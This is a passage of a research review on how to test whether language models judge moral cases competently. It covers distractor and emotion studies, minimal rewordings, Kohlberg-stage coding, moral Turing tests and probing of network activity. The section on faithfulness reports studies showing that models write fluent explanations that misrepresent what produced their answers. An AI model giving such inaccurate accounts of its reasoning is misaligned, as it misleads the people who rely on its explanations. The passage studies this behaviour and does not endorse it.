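The surprise party and the day of the week come from UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site's account of the February 2026 *Nature* paper in which Haas and colleagues define moral competence. Their main worry is the *facsimile problem*. OKdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* explains that a model can write what looks like a well-constructed moral argument while relying on statistical shortcuts. Standard test questions cannot expose this because they are already online. Psychologists also designed many of them to reveal human biases, and a model may have different weaknesses.

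A further difficulty is *moral multidimensionality*, which means that many considerations can bear on one decision and their importance depends on the context. Even choosing a restaurant dish can involve animal welfare, price, health and family custom, so a single verdict reveals little about what the respondent weighed. Haas and colleagues therefore want sets of cases in which one detail changes at a time, such as the age of the person affected or how serious a mistake would be. Some of these details should be morally relevant and others irrelevant.

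Norms also vary between cultures and areas of life, which Haas and colleagues call the problem of pluralism. They suggest that developing culturally specific tests may take a global initiative. Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter that he does not think current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

Techedt's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes a proposal for adversarial tests, which are meant to catch a model that relies on shortcuts by using unusual cases that a shortcut would get wrong. In one example, a father donates sperm to help his son have a child. The case resembles incest on the surface, but the donor and the mother are not related by blood.

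In *Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Moore and Gottlieb turn this into a pair of cases. In both, an infertile man's father helps the couple conceive. In one, he insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents.

A model that condemns both cases equally is probably reacting to the family relationship. Distinguishing them is also weak evidence of moral judgment, because several facts change at once and phrases like "licensed" and "explicit consent" suggest approval whatever the rest of the story contains. Two more versions, each differing from the clinic case in one fact, would help isolate the cause. The table shows the answers that three simple processes would produce.

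| Version | Condemns whatever resembles incest | Approves whatever mentions a clinic and consent | Weighs deception and genetic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband's father, sex, kept secret | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Husband's father, clinic, everyone knows and consents | Wrong | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Wife's own father, clinic, everyone knows and consents | Wrong | Acceptable | Wrong |
| Husband's father, clinic, husband consents but believes the donor is a stranger | Wrong | Acceptable | Wrong |

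In the third version, the child's genetic parents would be a father and his daughter, which greatly increases the risk of inherited disease. The wording barely changes, so a model that relies on the approving phrases would miss the difference. The researcher could also move the clinic appointment from Monday to Tuesday, which should not affect the moral judgment.

Pluralism complicates even this small test, because someone whose religion forbids donor sperm would call all four versions wrong, and the crude incest detector would also label them wrong. A fifth case with an anonymous donor would distinguish the two, because only the religious objector would condemn it.

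One student Moore and Gottlieb quote asked whether people could meet the same standard. The answer is least clear for irrelevant changes.

### Moods that should not matter

Some psychologists have found that the smell of cinnamon rolls makes people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower makes them less so. Critics dispute whether these experiments were sound. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for a similar effect in models. They collected 30 short stories and 30 images, with ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant of each. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, since these could excuse someone from their usual duties.

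They put each story before a moral question and tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models. One test used short scenarios with two actions, one that followed a moral rule, such as "Do not kill", and one that broke it. The researchers divided the model's probability of choosing the rule-following action by its total probability of choosing either action, and averaged over both orders of the options. In the other tests, the models judged 500 everyday acts and 250 Reddit posts. The table shows the largest effects of the unpleasant stories, in percentage points.

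| Test | Most affected model | Effect | Compared with no story | Compared with a neutral story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action in clear-cut scenarios | Llama-3.2-3B | Follows the rule less often | Over 30 | A little over 10 at most, for any model |
| Judging everyday acts | Qwen3-4B | Says "It's wrong" more often | Over 20 | Over 15 |
| Judging Reddit posts | Gemma-3-4B | Blames everyone involved more often | 7.1 | 4.5 |

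Any extra text could disturb a small model, so the neutral stories serve as a control. Every kind of story, including the pleasant ones, made Llama follow the rules less often, so most of its drop of over 30 points was probably due to the added text and not the stories' mood. Qwen's shift was mostly due to the mood.

The stories averaged 941 characters, about 16 times the length of a typical everyday act (57 characters) but less than half that of a typical Reddit post (2,158). This may partly explain why the stories had less effect on judgments of the posts. Images had a similar effect to stories, but a weaker one, in the two models that Shaw and colleagues tested with images.

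GPT-4.1 was much steadier. Its shifts on the everyday acts and the Reddit posts were not statistically significant, although unpleasant stories made it slightly but detectably less likely to follow the rule in clear-cut scenarios.

Shaw and colleagues did not give these questions to people, so their results are evidence against the small models' moral competence but do not show how much the models' judgments differ from people's. If unpleasant smells do make people harsher, a model that reacts the same way would resemble people in having the same fault.

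Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, did include a human comparison. They wrote the emotion into the description of each situation, so "buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter" became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy..." in one version and began with "Feeling remorse" in another. GPT-5.1 chose one positive and one negative emotion for each situation from a list of twelve and wrote the new versions. Seven models then rated the original and both new versions from 1, a clear moral violation, to 7, entirely acceptable or praiseworthy.

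The main test used 4,678 situations from Reddit on which people's moral views differ. Positive emotions generally raised the models' ratings and negative ones lowered them. Qwen-3-8B's ratings shifted most, rising by an average of 1.21 points with positive emotions and falling by 1.15 with negative ones. Those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash shifted much less, and positive emotions slightly lowered Gemini's ratings. A smaller human study found no such systematic shifts.

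Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. All four claims in a group received the same emotion. In up to 20% of cases, the unreasonable claims got higher ratings than the reasonable ones. If mood only raised or lowered every rating equally, the order would stay the same, so such a shift cannot explain this result. But Saim and Jiang chose claims that the dataset's creators had designed to be hard for models, so some of the ratings may have been close enough for a small random change to reverse their order.

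The emotions may also have been morally relevant. Some versions began "Out of anger" or "Out of compassion", which gives the person's motive, and many people think motives matter. Remorse raised the models' ratings even though it is a negative emotion. A model might treat it as a sign that the person takes the wrong seriously, which would be a kind of moral reason. Still, people did not respond to the added emotions as the models did, which is evidence against the models judging as people do, although individual reactions may again have cancelled out in the average.

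Saim and Jiang contrast their result with earlier work by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who found that models overlooked emotional cues that people used when judging Reddit posts. Both findings could be true if models give too much weight to emotions named in a single word and too little to emotions that a reader has to infer from a long story.

In both of the 2026 experiments, the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of mood, and small models shifted most. The results do not cover changes that add nothing to the case. Shaw and colleagues cite several audits, including van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in which the order, wording, labels or point of view of the answers affected the results. Oh and Demberg also found an effect when they relabelled the options.

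### Small rewordings that reverse the meaning

Morally relevant changes are central to a dispute about whether models can replace human participants. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue that models generalise to text that looks like their training data, but are not guaranteed to generalise to cases with a similar meaning. They tested this on 30 scenarios from the 2023 comparison in which GPT-3.5's ratings had almost perfectly matched people's. They changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, so that each sentence looked much the same but meant something different. For example, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him".

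They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 to 4. They also gave both sets to four models, including Centaur, the version of Llama 3.1 trained on psychology experiments. The instructions warned that some behaviours might seem bizarre and that surprising words were not errors.

| Respondent | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average change after rewording |
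|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 points |
| GPT-4 (mini version) | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 points |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 points |

GPT-4's ratings of the original and new scenarios correlated at 0.99, which means it rated the new scenarios almost as if nothing had changed. This would have been an excellent result if the changes had been irrelevant.

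Dillion and colleagues reply that many of the reworded scenarios made little sense. One was "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten", and another involved closing an elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" could get in. If a sentence confuses people, their average rating of it is a poor standard for judging a model.

They supported this objection with new data. People rated the reworded scenarios as more confusing than the originals (an average of 2.70 versus 1.45) and disagreed more about how moral the behaviour was. Across all the scenarios, the models made larger errors where people were more confused.

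Dillion and colleagues then pooled four models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and estimated how much worse the models did on the reworded scenarios than on the originals.

| Adjustment | Extra error on the reworded scenarios | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 points | 0.69 to 1.47 |
| For confusion | 0.63 points | 0.06 to 1.20 |
| For confusion and disagreement | 0.44 points | −0.21 to 1.08 |

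Confusion therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the gap. The last estimate is not statistically significant, but it is also very imprecise because there are only 30 pairs of scenarios. The data are compatible with anything from no remaining gap to one as large as the unadjusted estimate.

The second adjustment may also remove too much. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that people can disagree either because a case is contested or because their ratings are noisy. A model that does badly on contested cases has a weakness, and adjusting for disagreement partly hides it.

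Their other evidence comes from 72 new scenarios that people found much clearer (average confusion rating 1.58). These varied how much help or harm an act caused, how vulnerable the victim was and whether the person acted intentionally. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.95, and their errors were only 0.08 points larger than on the original scenarios, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

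This is good evidence that models can judge unfamiliar cases much as people do. It is weaker evidence against Schröder and colleagues' claim, because the new scenarios changed the wording along with the meaning. Descriptions of more harmful acts usually contain more harmful-sounding words, and a model could base its judgments on those words. Schröder and colleagues kept the words nearly the same in their rewordings, so that a model relying on them would fail. Dillion and colleagues also report how close the ratings were on each set, whereas Sauter and Schirmer measured whether models' answers shifted along with people's.

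Some of the disputed scenarios are perfectly clear, and GPT-4 failed on several of them:

| Change | People's average | GPT-4's average |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| *Taking a shortcut* → *running* on a marathon course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Paying off debts before buying *things for oneself* → *food for one's children* | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
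| Setting traps to kill *stray cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Noise in the human ratings cannot explain the first of these failures. People disagreed widely about releasing rightfully convicted prisoners, but if about half of the 374 participants rated that version, their average is accurate to within about 0.4 points, and GPT-4's rating is more than 5 points away. GPT-4 also gave running a marathon to win nearly the lowest possible score. No moral outlook would explain that score, and GPT-4 most likely responded to the familiar sentence about cheating.

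These four scenarios are hand-picked, so they do not show how often such failures happen. They also come from an older, small model, and the pooled estimate does not show whether GPT-5 makes the same mistakes. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-3.5 at predicting which scenarios would confuse people (correlations of 0.81 and 0.31), which suggests that it detects odd wording more often.

The results also count against the strongest version of Schröder and colleagues' argument. A system that responded only to similarity of wording would hardly have changed its ratings on any of their scenarios, but Llama's and Centaur's ratings changed on average more than half as much as people's did. Even GPT-4's rating changed by 2.4 points when rats replaced the cats.

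Average human ratings are sometimes an odd standard as well. Schröder and colleagues meant to make a good deed dangerous by changing it to helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection." People gave this an average rating of 1.76, but some of them may have missed the change too and read it as helping him across.

Even with the confusing scenarios set aside, at least one widely used model ignored clear and morally decisive changes when the sentence still looked familiar. Whether newer models do the same is an open question, which researchers could answer with little effort by writing a few hundred clear pairs of scenarios with nearly identical wording.

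### What passing would establish

Suppose a model is tested on ten new pairs of this kind, and people's verdict reverses in each. A model that repeats the usual verdict on the most similar familiar case would fail all ten. A model that guesses whether to reverse its verdict would have about a 0.1% chance of getting all ten right. A model that weighs the facts as people do would have about a 35% chance, if it has a 90% chance on each pair and the pairs are independent. Getting all ten right would therefore favour weighing over guessing by more than 350 to 1.

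But a model that only predicts what people will say might also have a 90% chance on each pair. If so, passing would not change the odds that the model is weighing moral considerations rather than predicting answers.

Different ways of weighing a case can also produce the same shifts in judgment. One respondent might add up separate scores for harm and intention, while another imagines being the victim. Both would judge a deliberate injury more harshly than an accidental one. More complicated sets of cases could rule out some of these possibilities. For example, if a bad intention counts for much more when the act causes harm than when it causes none, the respondent isn't simply adding the two scores. Each new pattern rules out some candidate processes, but several may always remain.

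In most of these tests, the model also doesn't have to find the morally relevant facts itself. *Discerning What Matters* criticises existing research for using prepackaged scenarios that already highlight the moral features. The phrase "rightfully convicted", for example, states the decisive fact outright. In ordinary life, someone asked to support a campaign would have to realise that the prisoners' guilt matters and then find out whether they were guilty. A model could respond perfectly to facts in a one-sentence scenario and still overlook them in a long conversation.

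Matching people's judgments on many cases would not guarantee a match on the next one. Schröder and colleagues cite a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that it is computationally infeasible to find, from observations alone, a system that responds like people to every possible input. They infer that every model must fail somewhere. This is a reason to keep testing a model on the kind of case it is meant for, though it does not show that the failures are common or that any of them concern morality.

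Errors can distinguish between processes that give the same correct answers, as they did in the research on children's subtraction. If people's verdicts change with something irrelevant, such as the order of two dilemmas, a model that works as they do should show the same change under the same conditions, while a model that is simply a better moral judge should not. If the process claim is true, a model should share people's mistakes, but the small models that Saim and Jiang tested made a mistake that people did not.

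## The reasons that models write

Very different processes can produce the same verdict, but a written reason contains more information than a verdict alone. If a model writes that pushing the person off the footbridge is wrong because it treats him as a mere tool, a researcher can compare that reason with the ones people give. The model's reasons would support the process claim only if they resembled people's, and if the stated reasons led to the verdict in both the model and people.

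Researchers have studied the reasons models give far more than whether those reasons led to the verdict. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of paid online workers. Only 33 also asked for reasons, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None tested whether a model's stated reasons were the basis of its verdict.

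Snoswell and colleagues think evaluations should focus on reasoning because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, so there is no correct verdict to score against. Combining many people's opinions does not solve this problem. Suppose Ann thinks that an act breaks a promise and that the promise was binding, Ben accepts only that it breaks a promise, and Cal accepts only that the promise was binding. A majority accepts each premise, but only Ann concludes that the act is wrong.

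On this view, people expect each other to be reasonable. A reasonable person reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Reasons help people cooperate by letting others predict what someone will do next. This works only if the person would treat the same consideration as binding in similar cases, so an argument that merely sounds human is not enough.

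### Kohlberg's stages

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, compared models' reasons with people's using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. In the best-known dilemma used to study these stages, Heinz's wife is dying, and he can't afford the only drug that could save her, which the druggist sells for ten times what it cost him. Heinz has to decide whether to steal it. The stages classify people's reasons, not whether they think he should steal. Someone who says that Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison is at one of the lowest stages, while someone who appeals to a universal right to life is at one of the highest.

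The researchers gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz, the trolley problem and a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth. They used three prompts and collected over 600 responses. Other models then assigned the responses to stages.

| Stages | Typical reasons | Models | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Avoiding punishment, self-interest | 1% | 15% |
| 3–4 | Other people's expectations, rules | 13% | 65% |
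| 5–6 | Abstract principles | 86% | 20% |

The models' average stage hardly varied between dilemmas, from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Asking a model to answer as a moral philosopher raised the average only from 5.20 to 5.61. Kasat and colleagues describe the models' responses to different dilemmas as "logically indistinguishable". They conclude that training has taught models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development behind it, which they call moral ventriloquism.

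That last claim goes beyond the data, because a stage is a broad category. Two answers can both be at stage 5 even if one appeals to the value of life and the other to a patient's right to the truth. Kasat and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation above 0.90 as evidence of rigidity, but the version they used isn't affected by differences between the dilemmas' averages. It would be just as high if every model scored a full stage lower on Heinz than on the other dilemmas.

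The comparison with people is also weak. No human participants answered these prompts, and one source cited for the human baseline, the Moral Machine, recorded choices but not reasons. The models that assigned the stages had also been trained as assistants and may overrate the language that such training encourages, and no human coders checked their work. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the judging models, and they concede that the highest stages resemble what developers train assistants to write. As a partial control, they point to a Qwen model trained for programming, which they say received less moral training and scored lower. But its average of 5.33 was higher than GPT-4o's 5.22 and the 5.00 of a general Qwen model of about the same size.

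The researchers also examined whether the models' stated reasons fit the actions they chose. Overall, the two were fairly closely associated (0.61 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1). A few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often combined high-stage reasons with actions that the researchers considered typical of lower stages. The researchers call this a logical inconsistency, but reasons at different stages can support the same action. Heinz might steal the drug out of love for his wife or because he thinks life matters more than property. An answer would be clearly inconsistent if it argued that life matters more than property and then concluded that Heinz must let his wife die.

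### Reasons before and after the verdict

A model writes one token at a time, so the reasons it writes can influence its verdict only if they come before it. Reasons written after the verdict might still correctly describe what influenced it.

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, compared the two orders on 640 accidents in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types. The researchers counted eight types as consequentialist (concerned with results), such as saving the most lives, and eight as deontological, such as treating everyone equally. Their score is the consequentialist share minus the deontological share, so 0 means an even split and 1 means all the reasons were consequentialist.

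| Order | Consequentialist minus deontological | Implied consequentialist share | Saving the larger group (1 = always) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then verdict | 0.05 | 53% | 0.79 |
| Verdict, then reasons | 0.23 | 62% | 0.64 |

On average, the reasoning that models wrote before the verdict was almost evenly split between deontological and other principles. According to the abstract, this reasoning tends to favour deontological principles, but that is true only in comparison with the reasons that models gave afterwards.

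When models reasoned first, they saved the larger group more often, even though fewer of their reasons were about results. This can happen because the labels "consequentialist" and "deontological" don't correspond neatly to verdicts. Treating everyone equally counts as deontological, but if every life has equal value, that is a reason to save five people over one. Models that mentioned equality more often also tended to save the larger group more often. A model can also choose a child over an old man because the child has longer to live, which counts as consequentialist, or because children are vulnerable, which counts as deontological.

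Samway and colleagues suggest that models that decide first rely on associations from their training and then construct a justification. The results are compatible with this, but the two sets of reasons could also differ because they partly defend different verdicts. Comparing only the accidents in which a model made the same choice whether it decided or reasoned first would remove this problem. The coding could also contribute to the difference. The researchers checked Gemini's labels by hand and found good agreement, but only on reasons written before the verdict.

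### Whether the reasons name what moved the answer

Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning may leave out what mattered most. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. In a common test, they add a hint to the question, such as a remark that favours one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

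Kasat and colleagues cite two studies of faithfulness. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models can write fluent explanations that misrepresent what caused their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that newer models built to reason, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, still routinely did this. So training a model to reason at length does not ensure that its written reasoning reflects what caused its answer.

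Samway and colleagues provide indirect evidence on moral questions. For each type of reason, they calculated the correlation across models between how often a model gave that reason and how often it saved the larger group. The correlations were generally much stronger for reasons written before the verdict, which suggests that these reasons are more faithful. But a correlation across models does not show that a particular reason produced a particular verdict. Training may have made some models both more likely to mention the number of lives and more likely to save the larger group.

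Experiments on prompts have already found influences that could be used in place of the hint. GPT-4o-mini usually answered "Yes" to the trolley question even when "Yes" meant leaving the lever alone. If it justified both answers with moral principles and never mentioned how the question was worded, its explanations would have left out the main influence on its answers.

Changing the case can test a stated reason more directly. Suppose a model writes that Heinz may steal the drug because life matters more than property. If this is its reason, the verdict should change when the drug treats only a mild rash and stay the same when the druggist sells at cost but Heinz still can't afford the price. If the verdict changes in the second version, the druggist's greed influenced the original answer even though it wasn't in the explanation.

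### Finding what matters in a case

Evidence on the quality of models' reasons is more favourable. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues asked members of the public and six models to do five things with a case: identify its morally relevant features, say how important each one was, explain why, give a verdict, and list any further information they would want. About 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs, answering a separate question about each skill.

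The first experiment used 12 published cases. Each model did at least as well as the human answers on every skill, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five. The second experiment used 12 unpublished cases that avoided morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. Three models did worse than the public at identifying the relevant features, and the other three, including GPT-4o, did about as well.

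The differences were modest, although the abstract describes this as a "striking reversal". The researchers' statistical model gives the odds that a rater would prefer one answer to another. For identifying the relevant features, these odds imply that raters in the first experiment would prefer GPT-4o's answers to the human answers in about 58% of comparisons. In the second, they would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in about 41%, Gemini 1.5 Flash's in 45% and DeepSeek's in 47%.

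The human baseline was also unusually strong, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. This makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive and their narrow losses in the second less damaging. The second experiment also included professional philosophers, whose answers did no better than the public's on any skill. The selected members of the public may have reasoned as well as the philosophers, or the raters may have been unable to recognise better moral reasoning. If the raters couldn't recognise it, their ratings might partly reflect how well an answer reads, and Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for style.

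### Rubrics and judges as settings

Lazar, who worked on both the survey and these experiments, also co-wrote a more optimistic paper, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026). It re-examined MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark for which philosophers wrote a *rubric* for each dilemma, a list of points that a good analysis should include. Another model judges whether a written answer satisfies each point. Leading models scored only about 60% to 75%.

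Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed points, while the models wrote an analysis, and a good analysis can leave out points its writer knows. So they asked seven models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, and used the same judge to check how much of the philosophers' rubrics the models' rubrics contained. The table shows the results for five of the seven models.

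| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's rubric | Score for the model's written analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |

They infer that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. But the small models did about as well as the leading ones, which may also mean that the test is too easy. A list of general points about harm, honesty and fairness would cover part of almost any rubric. Researchers could check this by scoring a model's rubric for one dilemma against the philosophers' rubric for another. To find out how a human expert scores on this test, they could have two philosophers write rubrics for the same dilemma and measure the overlap.

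Zhu and Lazar also found that models' rubrics contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers'. Most of the extra points were about good analysis in general, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or admitting uncertainty. The numbers of unique points about consequences, duties and role obligations were nearly equal, with 1,448 from the models and 1,330 from the philosophers.

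Their last experiment shows how much a score depends on the rubric. Under MoReBench's instructions, each criterion should be general enough for most good answers to include it. GPT-5.4 rewrote the 44% of the philosophers' criteria that it judged to break this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3, although the models' analyses had not changed. Every model gained 17 to 21 points, more than the 12 that had separated the best model from the worst.

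General points are easier to satisfy than specific ones, so higher scores were to be expected. Zhu and Lazar can reply that the original points broke the benchmark's own rules. That is a fair reason to doubt the low scores, but it doesn't show that the high scores are accurate. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on the new rubrics, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9, so the rubrics hardly distinguish between weak and strong models. GPT-5.4 also helped set the standard for a test it took, though its gain of 19.6 points was only slightly above the average of 18.4.

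Nobody has scored human analyses this way. As Zhu and Lazar point out, a score of 60% could therefore be below, at or above the human level. They also say their results do not show whether models reach their judgments for the right reasons.

### Moral Turing tests

Some researchers have people judge the reasons without a rubric. In a moral Turing test, participants read answers to moral questions by people and by machines, and either guess who wrote them or rate their quality. Seven of the 69 evaluations in Snoswell and colleagues' survey used some version of this test.

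*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, compared explanations of moral judgments by GPT-4 and by university students. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, 286 participants read the same ten pairs of answers. They tended to rate the model's answers as more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational than the students', but they could tell which answers came from the model. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the journal that published the study, attributes the higher ratings to writing style. Undergraduates answering a researcher's questions are also a fairly low standard. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) used a higher one and reported the result in their title, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist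 in perceived moral expertise*.

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) examined both style and participants' beliefs about who wrote an answer. The study collected yes-or-no verdicts and short justifications on 60 moral and non-moral scenarios from 30 people and two early versions of GPT-3.5. These models are several generations old, and a preprint appeared in October 2024. New participants then guessed who had written each answer and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They identified the source correctly 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one.

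In dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, like the footbridge case, participants agreed with the models' answers more often than with the human ones. This may have little to do with the quality of the reasons. The measure averages agreement with the verdict and agreement with the justification, and the newer model rejected these sacrifices more often than the human writers did. Participants who also opposed the sacrifices would have agreed with the model more often, whatever reasons it gave.

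The evidence on style is mixed. Longer answers, fewer typos and less use of the first person made participants more likely to suspect a machine, but these features did not generally predict whether participants agreed with an answer. This seems to count against the idea that style drives the ratings. However, when Garcia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers and add typos, participants no longer preferred the machine's answers to the footbridge-like dilemmas, which suggests that style mattered there. The two studies also measured different things, since a reader can find an answer intelligent and still disagree with it.

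Participants also agreed less often with answers they believed came from a machine, regardless of who wrote them. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. However, participants formed these beliefs themselves, so they could have attributed answers to machines because they disliked them. Randomly labelling the same answers "human" or "AI" would show whether the belief changes agreement.

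Even a perfect score on a moral Turing test would show only that readers accept a model's reasons or take them for a person's. A speechwriter can write a convincing defence of a decision that a politician made for other reasons, and readers could not discover the politician's reasons by rating the speech.

### People also explain themselves after the fact

People, too, often leave out what influenced them when they explain their choices. In an experiment from the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose pairs further to the right, but they said they had chosen based on quality, and nearly all denied that position had mattered.

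Something similar can happen with moral principles. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, the order of the dilemmas affected which principles philosophers endorsed. A philosopher may sincerely give such a principle as the reason for an earlier verdict, even though the order influenced both the principle and the verdict.

If people's explanations also leave out real influences, an omission in a model's explanation does not show that the model works differently from people. But similar explanations don't show that the processes are similar. A model trained on thousands of product reviews would also explain a choice of stockings by their quality, whatever had caused the choice. Psychologists therefore change one thing at a time and see what affects people's answers, rather than relying on the reasons people give. The claim that models and people reach their judgments by similar processes needs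 the same kind of evidence from models.

Someone deciding whether to trust a model's moral advice may be satisfied if the model keeps to the reasons it gives. Snoswell and colleagues also want those reasons to be the real basis of the verdict. One benefit they stress is that others can predict what the speaker will do, but this does not strictly depend on that second condition. Someone who thinks of a principle only after making a decision is still predictable if they then keep to it.

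Researchers could test whether the reasons that people and models state influence their verdicts. They would record the reason a respondent gives for one verdict, work out what it implies for several new cases, and check whether the respondent's verdicts on those cases follow it. People may remember the reason they gave and stick to it to be consistent, but a model in a new session has no record of its earlier answer. Researchers should therefore present the new cases to the model both in the same conversation and in separate ones. If its verdicts follow the stated reason only in the same conversation, the model may just be staying consistent with the earlier text. If they also follow the reason in new conversations, the consideration it cited probably has a stable influence on its verdicts.

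## Evidence from inside the models

Verdicts and written reasons are both outputs. Nobody could tell Flanagan's two weakly equivalent programs apart by their outputs, but anyone who read the code would see that only one of them doubles n. Researchers can inspect a language model in a similar way if its developer has published the weights. They can record every number the network computes on the way to a verdict, which nobody can do with a brain, and they don't have to trust a written explanation that may omit what influenced the verdict. Internal evidence therefore bears more directly on the process claim than verdicts do. But researchers still have to find out what the numbers represent and whether they affect the verdict.

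### Reading and changing a network's activity

A network processes text in layers. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds something to these numbers, and the network uses the final list to compute its scores for the next token. The numbers in the list are the network's *activity*.

To read a concept from the activity, a researcher compares texts that contain the concept with texts that don't. Suppose the activity at some layer were a list of only two numbers, and that stories in which someone gets hurt average (3, 5) while stories about bad table manners average (1, 5). The first number separates the groups, so a simple classifier, called a *probe*, could label a story "harm" whenever that number is above 2. A new story at (2.6, 5) would count as harm. With thousands of numbers, the probe uses a combination of them, which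 defines a *direction* in the activity.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the verdict may not depend on it. Two networks could both have the activity (2.6, 5) for the new story. The first network subtracts 2 from the first number and calls the act wrong if the result is positive. The second network ignores the first number, subtracts 4.4 from the second number, and applies the same rule. Both get 0.6 and call the act wrong, and the probe works equally well on both. Now the researcher lowers the first number by 1.6 and lets the computation continue. The first network's result falls to −1 and its verdict changes, while the second's stays at 0.6. The intervention therefore shows, as the probe could not, that only the first network uses the information about harm.

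Some researchers draw stronger conclusions from probes. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on examples of five approaches to ethics, including deontology and utilitarianism. It argued that if such a simple classifier can tell the approaches apart, the model holds the concepts in a form "usable for generation". But the model does not necessarily use them that way. Later checks in the same paper also found that the probes partly depended on surface features of the text. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious, noting that a probe's accuracy does not imply a causal role.

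*Steering* means pushing a model's activity along a direction. Its results can be hard to interpret, because a large enough push in any direction will disrupt a network, and the direction may carry something besides the concept, such as an unpleasant tone. Adding the "harm" direction while the model reads a harmless story shows only that later layers can respond to it. Removing it while the model reads ordinary stories about harm is a better test of whether the model normally relies on that direction.

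### Moral foundations in 14 models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They started from Moral Foundations Theory, which divides people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied seven open models with 7 to 70 billion weights, each before and after its training as an assistant.

For each foundation, they measured the model's average activity on about 200 one-sentence scenarios and on about 200 breaches of ordinary social convention. The difference between the two averages gave a direction at every layer. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, without showing the model the labels.

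Before assistant training, the models separated posts labelled with a moral foundation from non-moral posts in all 35 combinations of model and foundation. They had therefore learned this information just from predicting text. The separation was modest, though the paper calls the foundations "highly separable". In the median model, a randomly chosen post about authority scores higher than a randomly chosen non-moral post about 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For loyalty, the figure is 56%. Even these figures come from the layer that separated the posts best.

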